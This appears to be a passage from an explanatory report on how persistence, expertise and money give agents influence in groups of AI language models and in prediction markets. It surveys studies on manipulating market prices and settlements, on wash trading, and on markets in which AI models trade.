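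In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When two models from a family competed, the larger one won 67% of games in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81% in Claude 5 and 83% in Qwen 3.5. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their games, close to the one third expected by chance.

The study attributes the stronger models' success to consistency. An agent whose memory contains 12 copies of one label and 8 of another could choose the first label 60% of the time. Stronger models choose the majority label more often than that, so they keep repeating their original label while weaker models switch between labels. The study suggests that this is because stronger models are better at picking up patterns in their input. That ability is useful in many tasks, but here it gives a model influence without making its label any better.

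### AI agents in human groups

Consistency also helped AI agents shape the language of human groups. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. Each round, participants wrote a description, then saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The agents were all copies of one Qwen model.

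| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

When a group had only a few agents, they adapted to the humans and helped them agree. With an intermediate share of agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents made up three quarters of the group, agreement recovered, but the group adopted the agents' way of describing things. Groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". Groups with many agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and the humans in them agreed less with the final description. Each of these groups had only six humans, so the evidence about their reactions is limited.

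The agents had two advantages. As copies of one model, they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than humans did during the game. To test the effect of persistence, Chen and colleagues kept the agents' share at one third and told them to hold on to their descriptions. Final agreement fell by 9.6%, and the ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the wording more than doubled. The instruction gave the agents no new information about the shape, so this is a clear case of influence from persistence alone.

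### Specialists

Specialists may deserve more influence because they know things other agents do not. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which networks of 48 agents judged 20 statements about what various drugs treat. Some networks contained only copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Others also included versions of Llama with extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics.

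During the discussion, the share of agents holding the most common opinion rose by 3 to 4 percentage points among generalists with randomly assigned job titles, and by 17 to 19 points in groups with specialists. In an earlier summary based on half as many simulations, Savcisens and colleagues reported that specialists more than doubled the shift.

Much of the difference may come from how much the agents agreed at the start. In 65% of the generalist simulations, all the agents already agreed, so agreement could not rise. Groups with specialists began with about 70% agreement and never reached the generalists' final level. The metric measures agreement, not accuracy, so a larger shift does not mean that the specialists led the group to the correct answer.

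Some agents in the mixed groups consistently had more influence than others, but these differences explained only 3% to 6% of the variation in influence. Giving specialists job titles that matched their training had no detectable effect on the shift toward agreement. The specialists' different opinions seem to have mattered more than their job titles.

### When persistence is evidence

An agent with better evidence should change its mind less. Suppose A has taken ten measurements of some quantity, B and C have taken three each, and all the measurements are independent and equally reliable. The best estimate weights each agent's average by its number of measurements, so A should get 10/16 of the weight, or 62.5%. This is the influence A got by giving itself a weight of 0.8. That self-weight would be too high if all three agents had taken the same number of measurements.

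Some evidence suggests that right answers give agents more influence. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, in which the agents exchanged short messages containing an answer and one reason for it. On mathematics problems with two options, wrong majorities became right more often than right ones became wrong. Their fitted values imply that a friendly neighbor with the right answer had 11% to 17% more influence than one with the wrong answer, depending on the model.

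El and colleagues did not include a no-peer control, so part of this extra pull may come from agents solving the problem themselves when asked again. Three of the four models drifted to the right during discussion of political statements, so agents can also move together in one direction when no mathematical proof favors it.

Confidence is an indirect sign of good evidence. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, stubborn agents had the most influence, and confident agents tended to be more stubborn. An agent's confidence relative to its peers predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. More competent agents also tended to have more influence, but an agent can be confident without being competent.

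Following a confident agent can produce less error than averaging the group, even if confidence is an imperfect guide to who knows the answer. Suppose four agents answer questions with four options each, and each agent knows the answers to a different quarter of the questions. An agent gives the right option a probability of 90% when it knows the answer, and gives every option 25% when it doesn't. By the study's formula, following one agent on each question gives a smaller squared error than averaging all four if the agent chosen is the knowledgeable one more than 39% of the time. Random choice would pick that agent 25% of the time. The advantage can disappear if agents are confidently wrong.

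An experimenter can distinguish justified persistence from stubbornness by controlling what each agent knows. If A has ten measurements and B and C have three each, A should move 37.5% of the way toward the average of the others' estimates. If A also has only three, it should move two thirds of the way. An agent that moves equally little in both cases is not responding to the strength of its evidence. The experimenter can also give B a hundred measurements, A ten and C three, and tell A how many B has. A's new estimate should then give B's a weight of about 88%, however confident A was at the start.

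## Can money push a market price away from the truth?

In a prediction market, traders gain influence by staking money. A trader who has taken ten measurements has good reason to stake more than one who has taken three, but a rich trader who has taken none can outspend them both. How far this moves the price, and for how long, depends on how much money the other traders have, what they know, and whether they get a chance to win the rich trader's money.

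### What a price averages

The simplest exact result is that if all traders bet by the Kelly criterion, the price at which their bets balance is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved this in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. A Kelly bettor stakes the share of its money that makes its wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If the price is m, a bettor who gives the event a higher probability p stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on the event, and a bettor whose p is lower than m stakes (m − p)/m against it.

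Suppose nine traders have $100 each and believe that an event has a probability of 0.3, while a tenth has $2,100 and believes 0.9. The price is

(900 × 0.3 + 2,100 × 0.9) / 3,000 = 0.72.

An average that counted every trader equally would be 0.36. At a price of 0.72, the rich trader stakes $1,350 and each of the others stakes $58.33, so each side gets 1,875 contracts that each pay $1 if that side is right. If the event does not happen, the rich trader has $750 left and each of the others has $250. The table shows the results if the traders keep the same beliefs about a series of similar events, none of which happens.

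| | Rich trader | Other nine together | Price for the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $2,100 | $900 | 0.72 |
| After one event fails | $750 | $2,250 | 0.45 |
| After two | $136 | $2,864 | 0.33 |
| After three | $20 | $2,980 | 0.30 |

These changes match Bayes' rule exactly if we treat each trader's share of the money as the probability that its forecasts are the right ones. The rich trader starts with a share of 70%. It gave the first failure a probability of 0.1, and the others gave it 0.7. Multiplying 70% by 0.1 and 30% by 0.7 gives odds of 7 to 21, or 25% for the rich trader, which matches its $750 out of $3,000. The price improves in this example because money passes to the traders whose forecasts were better, not because any trader changes its mind.

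Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 traders who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs about the probability of an event, scattered between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the traders who put its probability at about two thirds were the richest. The spread of wealth across beliefs closely matched what a Bayesian with no initial opinion would conclude from the same rounds.

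They also proved that for any series of events, even one chosen by an adversary, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. Log loss is −ln of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened.

For one of the nine poorer traders, w is 1/30 and the limit is 3.4. That is almost nothing when spread over 1,000 events, but it guarantees little on a single event, because 3.4 is the penalty for giving a probability of only 3% to something that then happens. The first price in the example depends entirely on who arrived with money, and only settled bets can correct that. If a question never gets an answer, nobody loses money for being wrong about it. A manipulator who brings new money to each question can also undo the correction.

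The guarantee is relative to the best trader, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the traders share. Like any linear average, the price also doesn't move beyond the traders' shared estimate when they reach it independently. But splitting one trader's money among three copies of that trader leaves the price unchanged, so simple copying doesn't add influence.

Traders in this model do not treat the price as evidence, but they can do so by staking only a fraction k of the Kelly amount, as many bettors do. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full amount on a belief of kp + (1 − k)m, where p is the trader's own belief and m is the price. Each trader's weight in the price is then its wealth times k. If the rich trader in the example staked only a tenth of the Kelly amount, the price would be 0.41 instead of 0.72. A trader who knows little should therefore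 choose a small k, but a manipulator has no reason to.

Wealth can also be a sign of knowledge before any bet is settled. The economist Christoph Siemroth points out that traders with more to invest have a stronger incentive to research the outcome. Giving more weight to traders with larger stakes is then better than weighting all traders equally, unless those traders started out with worse information.

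### What it costs to move a price

The Kelly result assumes that buyers and sellers can find one another, which is difficult in a market with few traders. An automatic market maker solves this problem by always being ready to trade. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price receives the score of the new price minus the score of the old one, as Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, write it. In Robin Hanson's logarithmic version, the score of a price p is

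b ln p if the event happens, and b ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The operator chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. The rule rewards honesty because a trader expects to earn the most by moving the price to the probability it believes.

If b is $100, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9 pays 100 × ln(0.5/0.1), or $161, at the start. The trader loses that amount if the event does not happen and makes a profit of 100 × ln(0.9/0.5), or $59, if it does. Whether this is a good bet depends on the event's true probability.

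| True probability | Expected result of moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | gain of $37 |
| 0.73 | break even |
| 0.5 | loss of $51 |
| 0.3 | loss of $95 |

If the true probability is 0.5, another trader who knows this can move the price back and earn, on average, the $51 that the manipulator loses. The manipulator can push the price up again, but loses another $51 on average each time. The price is corrected only if someone notices the error and risks $59 to fix it.

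A larger b makes manipulation more expensive, but honest traders also need more money to correct a wrong price. The operator can lose more too, up to b ln 2 ($69 in this example) if the market opens at 0.5. In return, the market can work with few traders. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets using the logarithmic rule produced more accurate forecasts than markets in which people traded directly with one another, especially on questions that attracted little trading.

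### How a manipulator could make a price more accurate

Some people would pay to move a price. Politicians have bet on themselves to look like stronger candidates. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim and Zaki that news outlets mention a market more often in the days after a large price move. But Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that the presence of people trying to move a price can make it more accurate.

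Their argument builds on a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) generalizes the simplest version of that model, which has three kinds of participants. Strategic traders have private information about what a contract is worth. Liquidity traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth, which adds noise. Competing market makers set the price.

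Suppose one informed trader knows the contract's value v. Everyone else expects a value of v₀, with a standard deviation of s. The liquidity traders' combined order is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price to the value it expects given that total. If v and the liquidity traders' order are normally distributed, the informed trader does best to order (σ/s)(v − v₀) contracts, and each contract in the total moves the price by s/(2σ).

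If the noise σ doubles, the informed trader can hide an order twice as large in it. The market maker then moves the price half as much per contract, so the price is exactly as accurate as before, and trading still removes half of the original variance. But the informed trader's expected profit, σs/2, doubles.

Higher profits can attract more informed traders. Suppose learning v costs $25, and the only trader who knows it expects to earn $50. The table shows what each informed trader earns, before paying that cost, as more of them compete.

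| Informed traders | Profit for each | Profit for each with twice the noise | Variance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $100 | 1/2 |
| 2 | $24 | $47 | 1/3 |
| 3 | $14 | $29 | 1/4 |
| 4 | $10 | $20 | 1/5 |

With the original noise, only one trader finds it worthwhile to learn v. With twice the noise, three do, so the price becomes more accurate and the remaining variance falls from a half to a quarter.

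*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market with a trader who wants the price to be close to a target, and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from it. The other traders do not know the target exactly, but they allow for its average value, so that average has no effect on prices. If they expect the manipulator to buy 100 contracts, they treat a total order of 150 as a surprise of only 50. Uncertainty about the target acts as noise, which raises the profits of informed traders and can lead more people to become informed. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that rich manipulators with political agendas would be good for markets on climate change.

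The argument depends on several conditions:

- The other traders know that a manipulator may be present and which way it tends to push. Otherwise they will mistake its orders for information.
- They do not know exactly how far it will push. A fully predictable push cancels out and leaves no extra profit to attract anyone.
- The push is unrelated to the truth. A manipulator who knows the answer and always pushes away from it is not a source of random noise.
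- Traders can learn more by spending more. If nobody can get better information, higher profits cannot improve the price.
- Informed traders have enough money and are willing to risk it. An earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), explicitly assumes that traders are indifferent to risk.
- Informed traders can respond before anyone relies on the price.
- The manipulator cannot change the result that decides what the contract pays.

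### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the experiment. A contract was worth one of three amounts. Each half of the traders knew a different one of the two wrong amounts, so together they had enough information to identify the true value. Some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push prices up. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

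Porter's later experiment with Deck and Lin had the opposite result. Eight traders bought and sold a contract that was worth either 100 or nothing. Each had a private signal that was right two thirds of the time. Other participants, called forecasters, watched the market and divided money between the two outcomes. In most periods, a manipulator joined the market with four times as much money as an ordinary trader, or a third of the total. The manipulator knew the true outcome, lost nothing from bad trades and was paid only for how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome.

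Deck and colleagues compared average prices with the price that Bayes' rule would give for all eight signals together. Without manipulators, the correlation was 0.69. It was 0.59 when the ordinary traders had more cash, so extra money alone did not improve it. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02, so prices had almost no connection with the traders' evidence. Offers that nobody had yet accepted were still informative because the manipulators mainly affected completed trades.

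This was a deliberately severe test, with only one session for each condition. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions with less extreme manipulators. Traders could buy and sell a separate contract for each of three possible states of the world. Four of the eight traders knew that one of the two false states could be ruled out, and the other four knew this about the other false state. In some periods, two traders could earn a large bonus if a group of managers chose the policy that matched the state these two knew to be false.

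| | Everyone knows whether manipulators are present | Ordinary traders and managers know only that the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | over 90% | over 90% |
| Two manipulators | 75% | 68% |

The table shows how often the highest-priced contract was the one for the true state. A random guess would be right a third of the time, so the manipulated prices were still useful. But they were clearly less accurate than the unmanipulated prices, even though the two manipulators started with no more money than anyone else.

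The manipulators in both of these experiments knew something about the truth and had an incentive to push the price away from it, so their orders were not random noise. Those in the 2006 experiment simply wanted a higher price. None of the three experiments let traders pay for more information, so none could test whether manipulation attracts better-informed traders. The 2006 result confirms only that traders can discount a bias they know about, although Hanson cites laboratory experiments as confirming the theory.

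Manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust a price that is right. In an experiment by Choo and colleagues, managers who knew only that manipulators might be present often ignored the market. As a result, even in periods without manipulators, they lost 37% of what they could have gained from choosing the right policy. When manipulators were present, managers earned less on average than they would have by ignoring the market altogether.

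### Attacks on real markets

In a 2008 study, Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf concluded that historical attempts to manipulate American election markets rarely had lasting effects. Prices usually moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. Rhode and Strumpf also placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election.

Historical cases are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the price would have been without the attack. If a candidate buys contracts on a day with good news, the price might stay high because of the purchase or because of the news. An experimenter can solve this by choosing at random which markets to disturb, but 15 bets in two markets are too few to detect a modest long-term effect.

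Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the large field experiment that Galanis cites. They used Manifold, a site with thousands of markets where users trade in a currency called mana. At the time, users could not exchange mana for cash but could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. In each of 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or did nothing. They then compared the average prices in the raised and lowered markets.

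| Time since the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders pushed prices back slowly, and even more slowly after the first week. After seven days, 33% of the gap had closed in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. The gap closed by 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and by 23% in the others. The Metaculus difference would be expected if people rely less on a market's price when they have another source for the probability, but both differences could be due to chance.

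Rasooly and Rozzi explain the incomplete correction with a model in which 11 traders have beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a manipulator pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.55. The traders sell in response, but each will risk only a limited amount, so the price recovers only about 40% of the way. It recovers further with more traders, because they have more money between them. If the traders fully adopt the market price as their own belief, the price does not recover at all. This is the market version of persuasion bias, since the traders treat the manipulator's purchase as if it were evidence.

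The experiment is weaker evidence about large markets, because traders had little to gain by correcting these prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or two dollars, to move by five points. Under the pricing rule they describe, if a market at that limit correctly stood at 50% before the push, a trader who reversed the five-point move would expect to earn about 10 mana, or ten cents. A follow-up with 110 markets used a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and the bets averaged about $16. Prices again recovered only partly over the following week, but the reward for correcting most of them would still have been small.

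The lasting effect on accuracy was probably small too. After 60 days, each bet had left the price about 2.8 percentage points from where it would have been without the bet. If prices were otherwise accurate probabilities, this would add only about 0.0008 to the average squared error of a forecast. For comparison, a forecast of 50% always has a squared error of 0.25. Most users would not care about a difference this small, though someone who needs to know whether a probability is 50% or 53% might.

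### How much money a manipulator needs

A manipulator with far more money could do greater damage. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated election markets with 100 ordinary bettors and one "whale", a very rich trader with a fixed, mistaken belief. The ordinary bettors kept receiving new, noisy signals about public opinion. In these simulations, the whale needed about 40% of all the money to cause a meaningful error.

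They also derived a formula for the error once the price has settled:

price error = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's belief.

The formula agrees with the Kelly result. In the earlier example, the rich trader has 70% of the money. If the nine poorer traders are right that the probability is 0.3, the rich trader's belief is 0.6 too high, so the price is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 too high, at 0.72.

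This makes 40% a poor general threshold. In that simulation, the whale's belief was only 0.1 too high, so 40% of the money would move the price by about four points. A manipulator who bets as if the probability were 0.5 higher than it is could cause the same error with 8% of the money. The formula also assumes that the other bettors' beliefs are right on average. If they are not, a rich trader with a better estimate will move the price closer to the truth.

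When ordinary bettors revise their beliefs slowly, the price takes longer to recover. Smart and colleagues also let bettors herd by moving their beliefs toward the market price. Weak or moderate herding made little difference, but when bettors relied on the price alone, errors faded more slowly and the price swung back and forth.

Large bets have become easier to place. Smart and colleagues note that much of the older evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from sites with strict limits on each trader's position. In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, a large market on a public blockchain, and temporarily raised the market price of a Trump victory. Trump won, so the result does not show that the bet made the forecast worse. Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on trade sizes or total budgets.

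But limits also restrict the traders who correct mistakes. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined trading on the 2024 election at Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Where they lived was related to how they bet, but less so among more active traders and not at all among those with more than 100 trades, who accounted for most of the volume. There was no sign of the traders' political preferences in the prices.

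On another site, PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, bets followed party registration more closely. The sites and elections differed in other ways, so the limit may not be the only reason. Still, the pattern fits the theory. A limit stops one biased trader from controlling the price, but it also stops a well-informed trader from betting enough to offset a bias shared by thousands of small traders.

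### Changing the outcome instead of the forecast

All of these studies assume that a manipulator can change the price but not the result. If the manipulator can also change the result, a price far from the evidence may turn out to be right because the manipulator made the result match it.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found evidence that traders manipulated the outcome of a Polymarket contract on whether the price of bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. A trader who held the contract could influence which side won by buying or selling bitcoin just before the deadline. After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders on the exchange Binance in the final ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in periods when the result was nearly even and a small change in bitcoin's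 price was most likely to decide it.

Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of periods with the most unusual bursts of late orders, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. When a burst went against a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance just before the deadline, that side lost 34% of the time. Such favorites lost only 1% of the time in normal periods.

Large late orders would cause more upsets even if they came from traders with real news, so the upsets alone do not prove manipulation. The reversals are better evidence, because a price change caused by real news should have lasted. Within ten seconds of the deadline, bitcoin's price moved back by about a quarter of the late change in nearly even periods and about a tenth in the others.

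Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators because those accounts profited in the manipulated periods. The accounts made $8.2 million in those periods and broke even in the others, while ordinary retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods. Because the accounts were chosen for their profits, the group was bound to look successful, but luck would not explain why the bursts of orders appeared when the contract launched.

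Polymarket then changed the rule so that, from August 14, 2026, the contract settled on the average price over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then counted for only a sixth as much, and the late bursts largely disappeared. In the 79 days before Polymarket began using an average, the accounts that Dai and colleagues classified as manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In an equally long period afterward, the same accounts made $8,000. Some decline is normal in any group chosen for past success, but the disappearance of the bursts suggests that the new rule reduced their profits. A longer contract also helped. Late orders rose by only about 7% in Polymarket's 15-minute version, which had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one.

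Hanson and Oprea's argument does not cover this kind of manipulation. Traders could not have corrected the price by learning more about bitcoin, because the manipulators were deciding which side won.

Traders can also influence an outcome by how they act after they trade. In Chakraborty and Das's model, Alice and Bob each have a private signal, trade in turn, and then vote 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of their votes. Once Alice has moved the price above 0.5, she earns the most by voting 1, whatever her signal was. If Bob is likely to trade after her, the logarithmic rule leads her to set the price at 0.8 or 0.2, depending only on which signal she thinks he has. At 0.8, Bob earns as much by moving the price to 1 and voting with her as by voting against her, so a higher price would lead him to vote against her. The price then reveals little about what either of them knows. A similar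 problem could affect a company that asks its staff to bet on whether they will finish a product on time.

### Who supplies the information

Kyle's model predicts that a few informed traders will earn money from many uninformed ones, and researchers can look for them in Polymarket's public records. In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung analyzed about 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion in trades from 2023 to 2025. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram reports that about 3% of accounts earn profits persistently and account for most of the movement of prices toward the right outcome. Their trades predict later prices and respond to news as soon as it arrives. The majority of accounts generate most of the trading volume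 without making prices more accurate, and their losses fund the informed minority's profits.

This supports part of Hanson and Oprea's argument, since uninformed trading seems to reward informed trading. It does not show that more uninformed trading would make prices more accurate. A test of that claim would need to compare similar markets with different amounts of uninformed trading.

The 3% figure also depends on how one identifies skill. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), the method used by Gómez-Cram and colleagues detects accounts that persistently choose the right side of the markets they enter, but it cannot show why they do so. An account might have a better model of football matches, react faster to public news or have inside information. The reason matters for forecasting because the sample mixes sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency,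 and an account with a good model of football may know nothing about elections.

The traders who profit most are also not necessarily the best forecasters. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that 1% of the users who made money took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. Posting offers can earn money partly through patience. Monthly results were modestly persistent, but Akey and colleagues caution that this may reflect which accounts remained in the sample rather than skill. Their results concern profits, not the accuracy of prices, so they do not contradict the 3% finding.

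Trading volume is an even worse measure of information. In *wash trading*, someone trades with their own accounts or with partners, which creates volume without any real bet. A person who sells contracts to themselves keeps the same total wealth and position, and nobody learns anything about the event. Researchers at Columbia University looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that traded often with one another but rarely with anyone else. They estimated that wash trading made up an average of 25% of the volume over three years, according to *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025). The share was about 60% in December 2024, 5% in May 2025 and 20% in early October 2025.

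The Columbia researchers suggest that traders engaged in wash trading to qualify for a digital token that Polymarket might give to its most active users. Wash trading was more likely to peak after rumors about the token, while genuine trading peaked after news about the events being bet on. The estimated share of wash trading was 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used a narrower method and found much less. It counted only cases in which an account traded with itself or immediately reversed a trade with the same partner. These made up 0.97% of the volume in the median market and at most 22.2% in any of the 600 markets. These figures are lower bounds because the method misses circles of three or more accounts. The Columbia method can detect such circles, but it may also flag some genuine traders who deal mostly with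 one another.

The uncertainty matters for anyone who uses volume to judge how much to trust a price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, 51% of the gap closed within a week in markets with above-median trading in the previous 24 hours, compared with 19% in the others. That trading presumably came mostly from people willing to bet against a price they thought was wrong. A manipulator who trades back and forth between two accounts can make a market look just as busy without adding anyone who would correct the price.

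## Do markets and wagers among AI agents track the truth?

A market of AI models can be inaccurate even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Each trader has to infer what the others know from their trades, which can take several steps of reasoning. If the traders are copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake. Experiments in 2026 tested both problems.

### Contracts that trading can settle

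Even perfect reasoners cannot settle every question by trading. In the coin puzzle, the event happens exactly when two coins differ, and each expert sees only its own coin. Whichever side it sees, each expert assigns the event a probability of 1/2. Neither therefore has a reason to move a price of 0.50, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction.

Economists call a contract *separable* if traders can never get stuck like this, with everyone content with the price while the contract's value is still uncertain. Galanis uses a test from Michael Ostrovsky, in which a yes-or-no contract is separable if one can assign a number to each thing a trader might see so that the traders' numbers add up to more than zero whenever the answer is yes and less than zero whenever it is no. The coin puzzle fails this test. Each expert has one number for heads and one for tails. Adding up the two "no"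 cases (both heads and both tails) uses all four numbers once, and so does adding up the two "yes" cases, so the same total would have to be both below and above zero.

Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that if a contract is separable, rational traders bring its price to the contract's true value in every equilibrium, whatever the starting price. The theorem allows unlimited rounds of trading.

### Three traders who together know the answer

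Galanis tested this prediction with markets of three AI traders. They traded on whether an invented company's profits would exceed a million, which depended on three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. Each trader had £1,000 and traded one to three times, in a fixed order, with an automated market maker that used the logarithmic scoring rule. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so the models did not have to calculate this.

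All four versions of the market used separable contracts. The last column gives the price after each trader's first turn if everyone reasons perfectly and sets the price to the probability they believe.

| Version | Each trader sees | Contract pays if | True signals | Ideal prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
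| Hard | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | The other two traders' signals | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

In the very hard version, the third trader has to learn from a price that does not change. The first trader sees two yeses, so the contract pays only if the remaining signal is no, and the price should be 0.50. If it had seen two noes, it would have set the price to 0, so the others can infer that at least one of the second and third signals is yes.

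The second trader sees that the first and third signals are yes and leaves the price at 0.50. If the third signal had been no, the second trader could have inferred that the second was yes. It would then have known all three signals and moved the price to 0 or 1. Because it didn't move the price, the third trader can infer that the third signal is yes. The third trader can already see that the other two are yes, so it knows that the contract pays nothing.

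This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which each person can see everyone's hat but their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but Galanis found no sign that any of them recognized it in the market.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The median market price implied a 0.91 probability for the right outcome overall. It was nearly 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.50 in the very hard one, where the typical price didn't indicate which outcome was right.

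The averages are worse than the medians because some markets gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1. The mean squared error over all four versions was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 from leaving every price at 0.50.

Even the 0.73 may overstate performance. The weaker teams' prices drifted toward about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard versions, although the contract was worth 1 in the hard version and 0 in the very hard one. Each version always used the same true signals, so a general tendency to push prices up would look like success in the hard version.

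People also struggle with long chains of reasoning about one another. Galanis cites an experiment by Kneeland in which 44% of people reached the third level of such reasoning and 22% reached the fourth.

### Starting prices and public messages

In theory, a market's starting price should not matter. Galanis started the markets at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and detected no effect on average, though this part of the study had little power to detect one. In the very hard version, the worst markets did even worse when the price started on the right side of 0.50.

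In half of the market designs, traders could post public messages. Three honest messages would have settled every question at once, but allowing messages did not make prices more accurate. The test could detect an effect as small as 7% of the standard deviation of the error.

The traders did not share information freely. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public messages 40. They were more likely to reveal their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end, even if they knew that theirs would continue. The first two traders were hardly more open on their last turn, when honesty could no longer hurt them. Competition for profit may explain some of the secrecy, although telling traders to plan ahead did not reliably make them more secretive. A developer who controls all the models could avoid the problem by having them pool their evidence directly.

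More rounds of trading did not improve accuracy either. Telling a new set of traders what had happened in the earlier markets also did not improve accuracy and only made them more secretive.

More capable teams made smaller errors on average, mainly because fewer of their markets priced a wrong answer as certain. More capable traders also earned more, which is necessary if money is to give more influence to those who know more. But earnings also depended on the order in which traders took their turns. The third trader gained about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second lost £100. If profits carried over to later questions, some of the third trader's added influence would come from trading third.

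### The same markets with frontier models

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares the results with those of the four most capable teams from January. A price counts as right if it ended within 0.10 of the true value, and as confidently wrong if it ended more than 0.90 away.

| | January, four most capable teams | April, frontier models |
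|---|---|---|
| Easy, right | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium, right | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard, right | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard, right | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Very hard, within 0.10 of 0.50 | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Very hard, confidently wrong | 9.0% | 10.4% |

Across all the January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets had confidently wrong prices. The stronger models mostly avoided that error, but their prices were near 0.50 instead. These prices are less likely to mislead, but they still waste information, because the three traders' combined information was enough to determine the answer. Models have improved since April, and newer ones may be able to follow the whole chain of reasoning.

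AI traders have an easier task when each has good evidence of its own. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, ran 400 markets with ten GPT-5.2 traders. The event's probability was either 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw 200 random draws with that probability, enough to estimate it to within about 1.5 percentage points.

Maresca studied how a long wait for payment affects a market. Moving the payout from four days away to two years away cut the share of wealth in the market from 75% to 17%, but increased the pricing error by only 0.72 points. Paying interest on the contracts removed about 83% of that increase. When traders are this well informed, a price can stay accurate even if little money is in the market.

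### Ten copies in one market

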